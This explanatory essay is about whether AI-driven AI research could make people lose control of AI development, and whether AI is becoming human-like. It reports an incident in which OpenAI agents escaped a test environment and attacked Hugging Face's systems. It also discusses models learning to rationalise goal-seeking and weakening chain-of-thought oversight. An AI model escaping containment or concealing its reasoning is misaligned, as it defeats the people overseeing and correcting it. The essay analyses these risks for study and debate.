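# Losing control of AI development, and whether AI is becoming more like human intelligence

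## What the claim says and where it comes from

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their AI systems to help build the next ones. These systems do a growing share of the work of writing code, running experiments and testing other models. Some researchers and some heads of these companies think the main danger of advancing AI is that people may lose control of its development, because AI increasingly builds AI, faster than anyone can check or stop. A second claim, often made alongside this one, is that AI is becoming more like human intelligence. People dispute whether it is, and whether the similarity would make AI safer or more dangerous.

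The worry is about a process usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better still. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some companies use the term for any feedback from AI into the improvement of a model, while others reserve it for AI that improves itself with full autonomy. RSI in the loose sense is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the same article that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, has the strict sense in mind when he calls the project "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Much of the disagreement over whether RSI has begun is about what the term means.

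### Two things people could lose control of

"Loss of control" can mean loss of control of a system, where a particular AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. The *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, gives a similar definition, in which a model diverges so far from its authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the undesired outcomes. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a short-lived example. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a testing environment and attacked the computers of the company Hugging Face. OpenAI lost control of the agents for a while, but it could still respond and decide what to build next, and it paused some of the training of its latest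 models.

In the other sense, losing control of AI development means that people can no longer understand, steer or stop the process that produces new AI systems. There are no known cases of this, only scenarios. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* made prominent a scenario in which AI systems become able to build their own successors. Each version of Claude, the company's model, could then build the next "without human involvement", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Today's models have rare lapses in alignment, which is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what people want, including in situations its training did not cover. In the most alarming version of the scenario, as the Free Press Journal summarises it, these lapses compound with each successor, becoming more frequent and less understood, until people lose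 control. This could happen without any single system escaping.

Anthropic thinks AI will most likely continue to speed up software engineering while humans stay in control of model research and development, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Kahn reports that OpenAI also stresses that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

Writers switch between the two senses without noticing. Anthropic's post warns of humans losing control over AI *systems*, while Fortune (2026), describing the same post, says humans may struggle to control AI *development*. The two problems need different remedies. A secure test environment and an off switch help against a disobedient agent, but they do little for a company that lets its latest model design the next one even though its staff no longer understand why the latest model came out as it did.

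Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, found that most of the literature deals with constraining the AI itself and seldom explains what control is. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that control exists at different levels and always belongs to someone, so losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one, and one group may have control where another has lost it. That fits the distinction here. It also helps answer an objection they record, that people never had control and so cannot lose it. Nobody has ever steered AI development as a whole, so the objection is partly right. But the staff of a particular laboratory do choose what to train and when to stop, and they could lose the ability to make those choices.

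### How developers make current models

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the network over an enormous quantity of text, mostly by human writers. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). The training program computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is about 2.3 if *p* is 10 per cent and about 0.7 if it is 50 per cent. The program adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this a vast number of times. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal about how people argue and behave.

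Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says people grow modern AI more than they design it. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that researchers can find small mechanisms inside a network, much as neuroscientists find them in a brain, but no description they can fully understand captures how the whole network works. He calls large training runs experiments and says their results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

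Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, follows pretraining. The model attempts a task, such as solving a math problem or writing software. A grader scores the attempt, and the training makes whatever led to a high score more likely next time. When the training is for good conduct, the grader is usually another AI, which compares the model's actions with the developer's written principles (a "spec" or "constitution"). As a side effect of reinforcement learning, abilities that are easy to measure improve faster than others.

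Reinforcement learning also taught models to reason at length. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, and much of the strength of recent models comes from it. OpenAI rewards the outcome of the reasoning and tries not to grade the reasoning itself. If no reward depends on what the model writes there, training gives it no direct incentive to hide a bad plan, and people can read the chain of thought to see what the model is doing. Pachocki says people can rely on this less and less.

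### Human-level, human-like and superhuman

An AI system is human-level at a task if it performs as well as people do, whatever method it uses, and superhuman if it performs better. By contrast, it is human-like if it resembles people in its pattern of abilities and errors, in its motives, or in its inner representations, which are the patterns of activity that a network or brain uses to encode a thing or an idea.

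A modern chess engine is superhuman at chess but hardly human-like. It beats every human player by examining millions of positions, it never gets tired or afraid, and it can do nothing except play chess. Conversely, a program that faithfully copied a beginner's blunders would be human-like at chess but bad at it.

Likeness to human intelligence comes in degrees, and early chess machines had some. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), describes machines that gave numerical weights to such things as the value and mobility of the pieces, then chose the move with the greatest total. Wiener considered this closer to how expert but limited human players think than to the perfect play of mathematical game theory, because the machines and human players both depend on incomplete judgements of a position. The machines of his day played a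 fair amateur game. Later machines surpassed every human mainly through better evaluation and far more search, without needing to think more like grandmasters.

An AI system as a whole also doesn't cross the human level on a particular day, because it may be far above people in one skill and below them in another. Pachocki adds that a system can become very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses enough human capabilities, even if it doesn't match all of them.

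### Turing, Wiener and Good

The fear that machines might escape human control is older than the computer. Wiener notes that the Victorian writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines might come to rule over people. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing disputed the common claim that no machine can think for you. He described ways in which computers might learn and improve, and concluded that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He added that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In another warning from 1951, Turing considered the obvious safeguard of turning off the power at strategic moments. Even if that kept the machines subservient, he thought, "we should, as a species, feel greatly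 humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Turing's machines surpass people by learning, and neither passage describes a machine designing another machine.

Wiener argued that people may understand a machine too late to control what it does, even if they might in principle eventually understand any machine they make. A machine that works much faster than its supervisors can finish its task, with whatever consequences, long before they understand what it was doing. Their criticism then arrives too late to matter. As an example, he cited machines that learned checkers and could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. He wrote that these machines had escaped their maker's completely effective control.

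Wiener compared the supervisor's problem to ataxia, a condition in which patients with sound muscles fall over because they get no feedback about where their limbs are. Similarly, a supervisor with an off switch won't know when to press it without timely information about what the machine is doing. Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere once the machine has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", a condition that people working on alignment still recognise.

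Near the end of the article, Wiener turned to science, which he also regarded as a process of control and communication. Here he saw the opposite mismatch, because science moved so slowly that one scientist could survey only a small part of it. Automated AI research would remove that slowness from at least one science. The researcher would then be slow relative to the whole field, roughly as the supervisor in Wiener's argument is slow relative to the machine.

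The missing step, machines that design machines, came from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In an early version, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The famous version is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints the passage, and the argument in it is short:

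- An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
- Designing machines is one of those activities.
- So an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good had no doubt about the explosion, but it does not follow from the two lines above it. Those lines allow each machine to design a better successor, but the improvement could be arbitrarily small. If each successor added half the gain of the one before, machines would keep improving forever, but their intelligence would level off. We need measurements and models of growth to determine whether the real gains grow or shrink.

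The passage is best known for calling such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make". People less often quote Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was hopeful on balance, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge thought Good was too optimistic. He replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

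Good also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry" and thought people would probably build it in their own image. He expected machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles those would be based on.

### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

The most prominent recent statement of this worry is an essay that Pachocki, who helps lead OpenAI, published on 6 September 2026. He writes that OpenAI's internal results lead him to expect that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, with AI systems increasingly driving their own development over the next few years. He is concerned that no one is prepared for this. The essay doesn't include the internal results, so outsiders have to take the forecast partly on trust. Pachocki is well placed to know, but he may also have an interest in promoting the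 forecast, because his company is trying to achieve recursive self-improvement. However, he also calls for mandatory limits on his company's own product, which is unusual in marketing.

Pachocki also argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so people cannot assume that it holds human principles by default or extends them to new cases as a human would. He grants that models can simulate facets of human behaviour, and his argument leaves open that a model might share human principles. But he wants developers to show that it does before anyone relies on it.

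He thinks they cannot show it yet because alignment has to carry over to situations that training never covered. He separates goal alignment, whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, from value alignment, whether it holds to general principles when its instructions are unclear or somebody is trying to trick it. Developers have two main ways to produce value alignment, and he sees a weakness in each. They can reward good conduct during reinforcement learning, which works well on average but fails where the training had gaps. The agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating humans but broke other rules that were just as much in the spirit of what they had learned. Developers can also steer the model towards the decent characters it absorbed from human text in pretraining. But hard training on difficult objectives can teach the model to adjust its decent-seeming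 thoughts until they permit whatever achieves the goal.

Pachocki sees the need for defences against other AI as the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. Kahn calls this circular, because it answers powerful AI with more powerful AI. That is a little unfair, since a defender may need strong tools against attackers who will build theirs regardless. But the argument depends on alignment. Pachocki himself says the defence needs AI that is aligned as well as powerful, and he thinks no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He would steer automated research towards alignment and monitoring, slow down where confidence is lacking, and turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into widely mandated ones. He writes that the core challenge of automating AI research is to get there "in a way that keeps people a part of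 the continued improvement process".

### The argument in six premises

The following argument that losing control of AI development is the main danger draws on these sources and the wider debate.

1. AI does a growing share of AI research, meaning all the work of making better AI systems, from ideas and code to training runs and testing.
2. This speeds up progress in a way that feeds on itself, because better systems do better research.
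3. Oversight falls behind. People, or tools they trust, can no longer check what AI systems do and correct it in time.
4. Competition between companies and between countries prevents anyone from slowing down for long enough to let oversight catch up.
5. The resulting systems do not reliably want what people want.
6. The harm exceeds that of other AI dangers, such as deliberate misuse.

Pachocki defends only some of the six premises. He argues at length that oversight is weakening and that alignment is unsolved. He expects self-feeding acceleration but gives no model of growth to support it. He says that OpenAI pursues RSI because it believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier, which is the competition premise applied to one company, yet he also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He mentions engineered pathogens and an extreme concentration of power, but never argues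 that runaway development is worse than either.

The premises about automation, oversight and competition are enough to imply that people would lose control of AI development. Whether that would be a disaster depends on what the systems want. If they were all as docile as Good hoped, people might lose control and still get much of what they wanted, though it is unclear which people would. Self-feeding acceleration makes the problem more urgent but is not strictly necessary, because oversight could fail even at a steady rate of progress if each generation of models were harder to understand than the last. The final premise is needed only to call this the "main" danger, so someone who rejects it can still think the danger is serious.

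A reader who finds each step plausible can easily overrate the whole argument. If each of the six premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 53 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and they are somewhat too low for anyone who thinks the argument does not need the premise about acceleration.

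### The claim about human likeness

The second claim is that AI systems become more human-like as they advance. This could mean that their abilities and errors, their inner representations, or their motives come to resemble ours. A system can resemble us in one of these ways but not another. For example, a network might encode the idea of a dog much as a brain does but have nothing resembling affection for dogs.

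Neither claim entails the other. Development could run out of control with systems that are nothing like people, which is the case that worries Pachocki, or with systems that closely resemble people, even in their ambition and self-deception. Engineers could also make AI steadily more human-like over decades while staying in control, testing every version and stopping whenever they chose. Evidence that models are becoming more or less like us would therefore not show that anyone is losing control.

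AI's likeness to human intelligence matters to the argument about losing control in two ways. People have long practice in reading and predicting other people, so they may find it easier to oversee a mind that works like theirs. A system with human-like motives might also more reliably want what people want than an alien one would, or it might want power, as people sometimes do.

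## How much of AI development AI already does

The argument about losing control assumes that AI does a growing share of AI research. Since June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both published internal figures. In November, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests AI models, added an outside assessment of Anthropic. AI clearly does a large and fast-growing part of the labour at both companies. It is harder to say how much faster the models improve as a result, and the most striking numbers are mostly poor guides to that.

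### From the research question to the release

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. This division follows a scheme by the research group Epoch AI.

People still make nearly all of the high-level decisions. When OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents by type of work, it found that every type grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. Anthropic also finds that Claude is well behind skilled people at choosing goals. In one project, its agents designed every experiment on an open problem in alignment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. Ordinary users divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000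 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

AI has taken over coding more than any other part of AI development. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Some seven months later Redwood Research, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, doubted that this had come true even at Anthropic. The company's leaders have since put the share at 90 per cent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code, while the 80 per cent figure covers only merged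 lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines, so people typed even less than a fifth of the merged code.

Anthropic's staff do not fully agree on how good this code is, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about equal. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The engineers now mostly direct and review, and Claude does some of the reviewing too. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over old code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

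AI is also very good at running experiments once somebody has fixed the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these results as a speed-up of real training, since they depend heavily on how inefficient the original code is. The comparisons between models and with the researcher are more informative than the multiples.

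Much of the work of running experiments is keeping the computing systems running, and agents help with that too. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible in about two hours. This would normally have taken two to three days. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

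AI has a mixed record at judging results and using them to decide what to try next. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models only the work up to each moment and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

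Anthropic had deliberately picked moments at which the researcher chose badly, so this result doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the researcher overall. In a second set of 127 moments, where the human's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time, which also makes it less likely that the judge simply favours Claude. A model like this would be useful to consult when a project is stuck, but it would be a poor replacement for the person running the project.

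Only people decide whether to scale up a model, stop training it or release it. So at both companies, AI does the most where the goal is clear and results are easy to check, and the least where someone has to decide which goals are worth pursuing.

### Anthropic's index and OpenAI's intern

Code is only part of research, so both companies have looked for broader measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development (R&D) Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its levels. At AL0, AI is not involved. At AL3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5, it finds a problem, works out what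 to do about it, and builds, tests and deploys a solution, all without a human.

By August 2026, 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D was at AL4, the level at which the company says Claude "leads" the work, although a person still writes the prompt and supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Roughly two thirds was therefore at AL3, where Claude did large parts under close direction.

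Accounts differ on where the rise began. *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (Mint and Business Today) gives less than 1 per cent in February, while *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, in The Business Times) gives 1 per cent in March. The rise is steep either way. The ratings themselves are a bigger source of uncertainty. Anthropic based them on Slack messages and other work records. It concedes that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The ratings could also change because staff have started to describe their work differently.

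In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced a target of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 it said that, by its own measurements, it had one. It uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person several days. It hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

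According to OpenAI's supporting figures on its staff's use of agents, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

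*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, in eWeek, points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that works for eight hours adds a full workday to the total, whether it hits a dead end or finishes something that would take a person a month.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to check whether agents succeeded at what researchers asked of them. Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026. But among the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed a human to intervene at least once. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may make the success rates too high if those tasks failed more often than the rest. The description of the agents as interns is still fairly apt, since an intern who needs help with most day-long tasks is useful.

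### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted outside measure of what AI systems can do on their own. METR collects tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It runs an AI system on these tasks and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the system's chance of success on this curve is 50 per cent.

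According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model's time horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The odds of success therefore fall from 4:1 to even as the task length doubles about 3.4 times. Because the curve relating success to task length is logistic (S-shaped), each doubling cuts the odds by about a third. The model would therefore succeed about 60 per cent of the time at a task of 2 hours 24 minutes, and about 40 per cent of the time at one of 9 hours 38 minutes.

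A horizon of nearly five hours measures how long the tasks take a human, not how long the model worked. It also doesn't mean that a company can leave the model alone for an afternoon and rely on what it finds.

Anthropic estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles roughly every four months, down from every seven. Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks a year after that. If the trend holds, AI could complete tasks that take a person weeks in 2027.

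The newest values can't show whether the trend is holding, because METR is running out of long tasks. METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, so it needs enough tasks that the model fails. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of results or on extending the curve beyond the data. This was already a problem with Opus 4.5, where the upper end of the estimated range was over 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from limited data. For Mythos Preview, METR gave only a figure of "at least" 16 hours and said that this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks.

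### Why faster work need not mean faster progress

Suppose that AI makes a large part of research much quicker. How much quicker does the whole become? The standard answer is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times faster. Take a project of 100 hours. If 80 of the hours become ten times faster, they shrink to 8. The other 20 hours do not shrink. The project now takes 28 hours, and 100/28 is about 3.6. Even if the 80 hours shrank to nothing, the project would still take 20 hours, so the gain could never exceed a factor of five.

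Claude's 80 per cent is a share of the code, though, not of all the work at Anthropic. If writing code had been half of that work, Claude's share would be 40 per cent of the whole, and making that part ten times faster would make the whole only about 1.6 times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
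|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The law is reassuring while people still do a fifth of the work, because even unlimited machine speed would accelerate research little more than a modest improvement in AI would. But the maximum speedup rises very quickly as the last few per cent of the work is automated, so a company could see years of moderate gains and then a large jump when it automates the final human tasks. Whether faster research would then lead to still faster research depends on the returns to research effort.

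Anthropic's engineers now produce so much more code that human review of it has become a bottleneck, and staff have more ideas for projects than the company can pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and expects computing power to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so the increase isn't due to agents alone.

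The human share of the work may matter less than it appears to. Anthropic argues that great ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If people spend their time setting direction, which is a small fraction of the work, each of them can steer far more of it than before. This seems right about a good deal of AI research, but somebody also has to know which results to trust.

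Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, estimates the gain in researchers' output from a different figure: in the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every result needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double both the number of results and the amount of code. So if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, an eightfold rise means researchers must be using code in place of other kinds of effort. In all of Kwa's models, a researcher's output then more than doubles.

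Others at METR disagree with him, and much depends on the assumption about quality. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". One reader who replied to Kwa described a plausible alternative from product development, in which easier coding lets a team test more ideas but the team finds good ones about as often as before. In that case, much of the extra code goes into ideas that don't work out.

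Two outside analyses support the suspicion that output is growing faster than progress. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models may do better, but the agents failed where Anthropic's own data suggest they would. Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI itself reports rising success rates, so his interpretation is hard to rely on alone.

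### An outside estimate of the acceleration

A more direct approach is to check whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts this with unusual access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

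METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The central estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

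METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to make a model) did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but calls that number very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI still contributes mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

Anthropic had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. METR's central figures do not strictly contradict this. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for four fifths of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. But that is close to twofold and the margins of error are wide, so Anthropic's finding is much less reassuring than it was. METR also compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data, and said that the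 public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by KSL in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The estimate is higher than many outsiders had expected. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had judged that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. One reason for the gap is that outsiders see only released models. Thezvi notes that from those models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. The technical report on Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration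 of about 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has kept internal.

METR also gives two reasons its estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, the kind AI training improves fastest, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to a normal pace look like an acceleration.

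Staff report much larger gains. In March 2026, 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams answered a poll, and the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the best internal model put the gain at about twelvefold. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and faster individual work doesn't necessarily speed up the company by the same amount. Still, the polls and the index can both be right. If AI made half of the company's work twelve times faster and left the other half unchanged, the overall speedup would be a factor of 1.8 by Amdahl's law.

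Outsiders will find this hard to check, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is a real safety concern. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers are unsure how to interpret much of it. METR takes donations, and it accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access and free use of their models.

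Outside review has already made some difference. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It particularly criticised the staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration well before full automation, and its own later estimate suggests that something like this has since happened.

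The companies themselves are the only source for the other figures. Anthropic's code share and index come from its own records, and OpenAI supplied its agent-workdays, success rates and claim to have built a research intern. METR's assessment of acceleration covers only Anthropic. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor measures such as the index.

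## Whether faster AI research would feed on itself

Faster AI research would feed on itself only if each improvement made the next one come sooner. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as they used to, but this does not mean that the acceleration will continue. AI might speed up research once, as the microscope sped up biology, and progress might then settle at the new pace or gradually slow.

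In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say AI could speed up its own development enough to compress years of progress into months or less, which they call an intelligence explosion. They describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. The 22 authors include Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

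The proposed loop has two steps. As AI systems become better, faster and cheaper to run, a company can use the computers it already has to do the work of more researchers. This larger automated workforce then builds better systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

That workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten either way. By comparison, frontier developers employ thousands. The calculation assumes that an expert-level AI system would cost no more to run than today's models do.

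This kind of feedback is not unusual. For example, engineers have long used computers to design better chips, and this has not led to explosive progress. Chan and colleagues think AI could differ because it would take over a growing share of the research, so each advance would speed up more of the next round. They focus on software because a company can use an improved model almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

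### The growth equation

A simple equation separates a loop that accelerates from one that fades:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^*p*

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, for example how much a company can get out of a fixed amount of computing power, and the left-hand side is the speed at which *A* rises. The constant *k* sets the initial speed. The exponent *p* determines how much a higher *A* adds to the speed. (Neither letter means what it did in Amdahl's law.)

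Let *A* start at 1 and let *k* be 0.5 a year, so that *A* initially grows at 50 per cent a year whatever the value of *p*.

| *p* | *A* after 2 years | *A* after 3 years | *A* after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 7.39 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 16 | no finite value |

With *p* at 0.5, the growth rate has halved to 25 per cent a year by the time *A* reaches 4. The software keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. With *p* at 1, growth stays at 50 per cent a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. With *p* at 1.5, the rate is 100 per cent a year when *A* is 4 and 200 per cent when *A* is 16. The solution is then *A* = 1/(1 − *t*/4)², which grows without limit as *t* approaches four years, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

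All three cases fit Good's description of machines designing better machines, but only the last accelerates. People might recognise an explosion late, because in the table *A* is less than 50 per cent higher after two years with *p* at 1.5 than with *p* at 1, and real measurements of AI progress are noisy.

### Where the exponent comes from

Chan and colleagues borrow a formula from the economics of innovation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

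d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *E*^λ · *A*^(1 − β)

*E* is research labour and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers repeating each other's work. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their combined output by only 1.7. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is above zero, the same researchers achieve a smaller percentage improvement each year. Economists have found this pattern in fields from farming to computer hardware, where steady progress has taken more and more research.

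*E* depends on hiring as long as people do the research, but under full automation it depends on *A*, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same machines. Replacing *E* with a multiple of *A* turns the right-hand side into a constant times *A*^(1 + λ − β). So *p* = 1 + λ − β, and the loop accelerates if λ is greater than β.

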